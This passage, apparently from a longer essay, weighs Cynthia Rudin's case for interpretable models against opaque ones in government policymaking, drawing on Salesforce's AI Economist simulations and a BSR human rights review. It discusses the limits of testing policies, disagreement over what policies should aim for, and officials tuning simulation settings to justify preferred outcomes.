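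### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use inherently interpretable ones. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, it could replace the model. The person it concerns usually can't tell whether it is wrong about her.

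Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or income, many models often fit the data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. A milder version would only require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

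Readable models sometimes perform worse. In Zheng and colleagues' tax simulation, linear planners did significantly worse than standard tax systems. Rudin could answer that the failure of one simple form doesn't rule out others, such as a short decision tree. That is reasonable, but it means a government has to search for a good readable model and may not find one. An advantage of the milder proposal is that it lets the public see how much worse a readable policy would perform.

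Another objection is that people may read a simple model and still miss its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that showing people how a model reached its predictions could make them less likely to notice large errors. The simulated governors' policy was a linear formula, but its weights were also easy to misread.

This objection is strongest against the idea that making a model readable makes people trust it. Rudin's argument doesn't depend on that idea. Atf and Lewis quote a 2022 paper by Rudin and colleagues as saying that interpretable models may also engender distrust, which is useful if the model is bad. In the example of the mistyped weight, the itemised letter was better than the vague one because it could lower people's trust. If a study found that explanations always raise trust, that would be a bad sign, because they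 would also raise trust in algorithms that don't deserve it.

### Policies that nobody can test first

A good record can justify trusting an aircraft collision avoidance system because engineers can test it against huge numbers of simulated encounters, and everyone agrees that planes shouldn't collide. Governments usually can't test a national policy this way, and people usually don't agree on what it should achieve. A country can't go through the same pandemic twice under different rules, and by the time it has a record to judge, the policy has already affected everyone.

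Governments can test some learned policies. A city could offer the rent grant in randomly chosen districts and compare evictions there with those in other districts, and Eva's predictions could be checked against new evidence every day. Such results can support warranted trust with little explanation. But the main evidence for a lockdown or a new tax system is likely to come from a simulation, and a policy trained in that simulation may share its errors.

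Reading a model can still reveal flaws that don't show up in its score. For example, the chart of weights for the simulated governors' policy showed that the policy loosened restrictions simply because time had passed. A tester could have found the same flaw by simulating a dangerous variant late in the pandemic, but only if they had thought to try that.

But the weights can't show whether the simulation is accurate. So an explanation can give people reasons to distrust an untested national policy, but not enough reason to trust it.

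The other difficulty is that people disagree about what a national policy should achieve. A tax schedule can't be checked against a correct answer, as a model that reads postcodes can. A schedule that scores well on one weighting of equality and productivity may be a bad one to someone who would weight them differently.

This supports a demand for explanation, though not necessarily for a readable model. A voter who thinks a pandemic policy undervalues health needs to know how much weight officials gave to health in the reward. Coglianese and Lehr's approach would require officials to publish that weight, which they could do as easily for a neural network as for a linear formula. Rudin's side can reply that a published reward doesn't reveal everything the policy trades away, such as the meals that families skip to keep their homes. Someone has to notice such losses in the rule or in its effects.

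### Simulations as justification

According to the Salesforce blog post *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, the company commissioned a human rights review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies, before it released its pandemic research. BSR warned that a simulation has a "veneer of precision and objectivity", which may lead people to act on its results without outside review or real-world trials. The blog post also lists explainable decisions among the features that AI for policymaking needs. But an explanation of the policy could add to misplaced trust if readers take an accurate account of the policy as evidence that the simulation is accurate.

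BSR also foresaw that officials might adjust a simulation's settings until it supported a policy they already wanted. The pandemic model makes this easy, since the subsidies it recommends depend heavily on the weight given to health.

Making the model readable wouldn't prevent such tuning. Suppose the city's officials want to pay fewer rent grants. They could raise the penalty for spending, retrain the policy, and repeat until it refuses as many tenants as they like. The resulting formula would fit on one line, and every refusal letter would describe it accurately. The officials could then say the computer had found the best rule. To expose them, someone would have to know which settings they had tried and why they stopped where they did.

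The review also found that the simulation's data didn't distinguish people by race, gender or age, so the simulation couldn't show whether a policy would lead to more job losses or deaths in one group than in another. An explanation of the policy wouldn't reveal this problem, even to someone who understood every weight.

Salesforce responded by publishing a "simulation card" that describes the simulation's data, assumptions, performance and limits. It also stated that the simulation was not designed to inform real policy. People who want the code have to give their name, affiliation and intended use, and agree to a code of conduct. These requirements may discourage careless use, but they depend on people being honest about their intentions.

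The company also left interactive controls out of its public website so that visitors couldn't change the priorities and use the site as a policymaking tool. But this makes it harder for voters to see how much the answer depends on whoever chooses the settings. With the controls, they could change the weight on health and watch the recommended subsidies go from billions of dollars to trillions.
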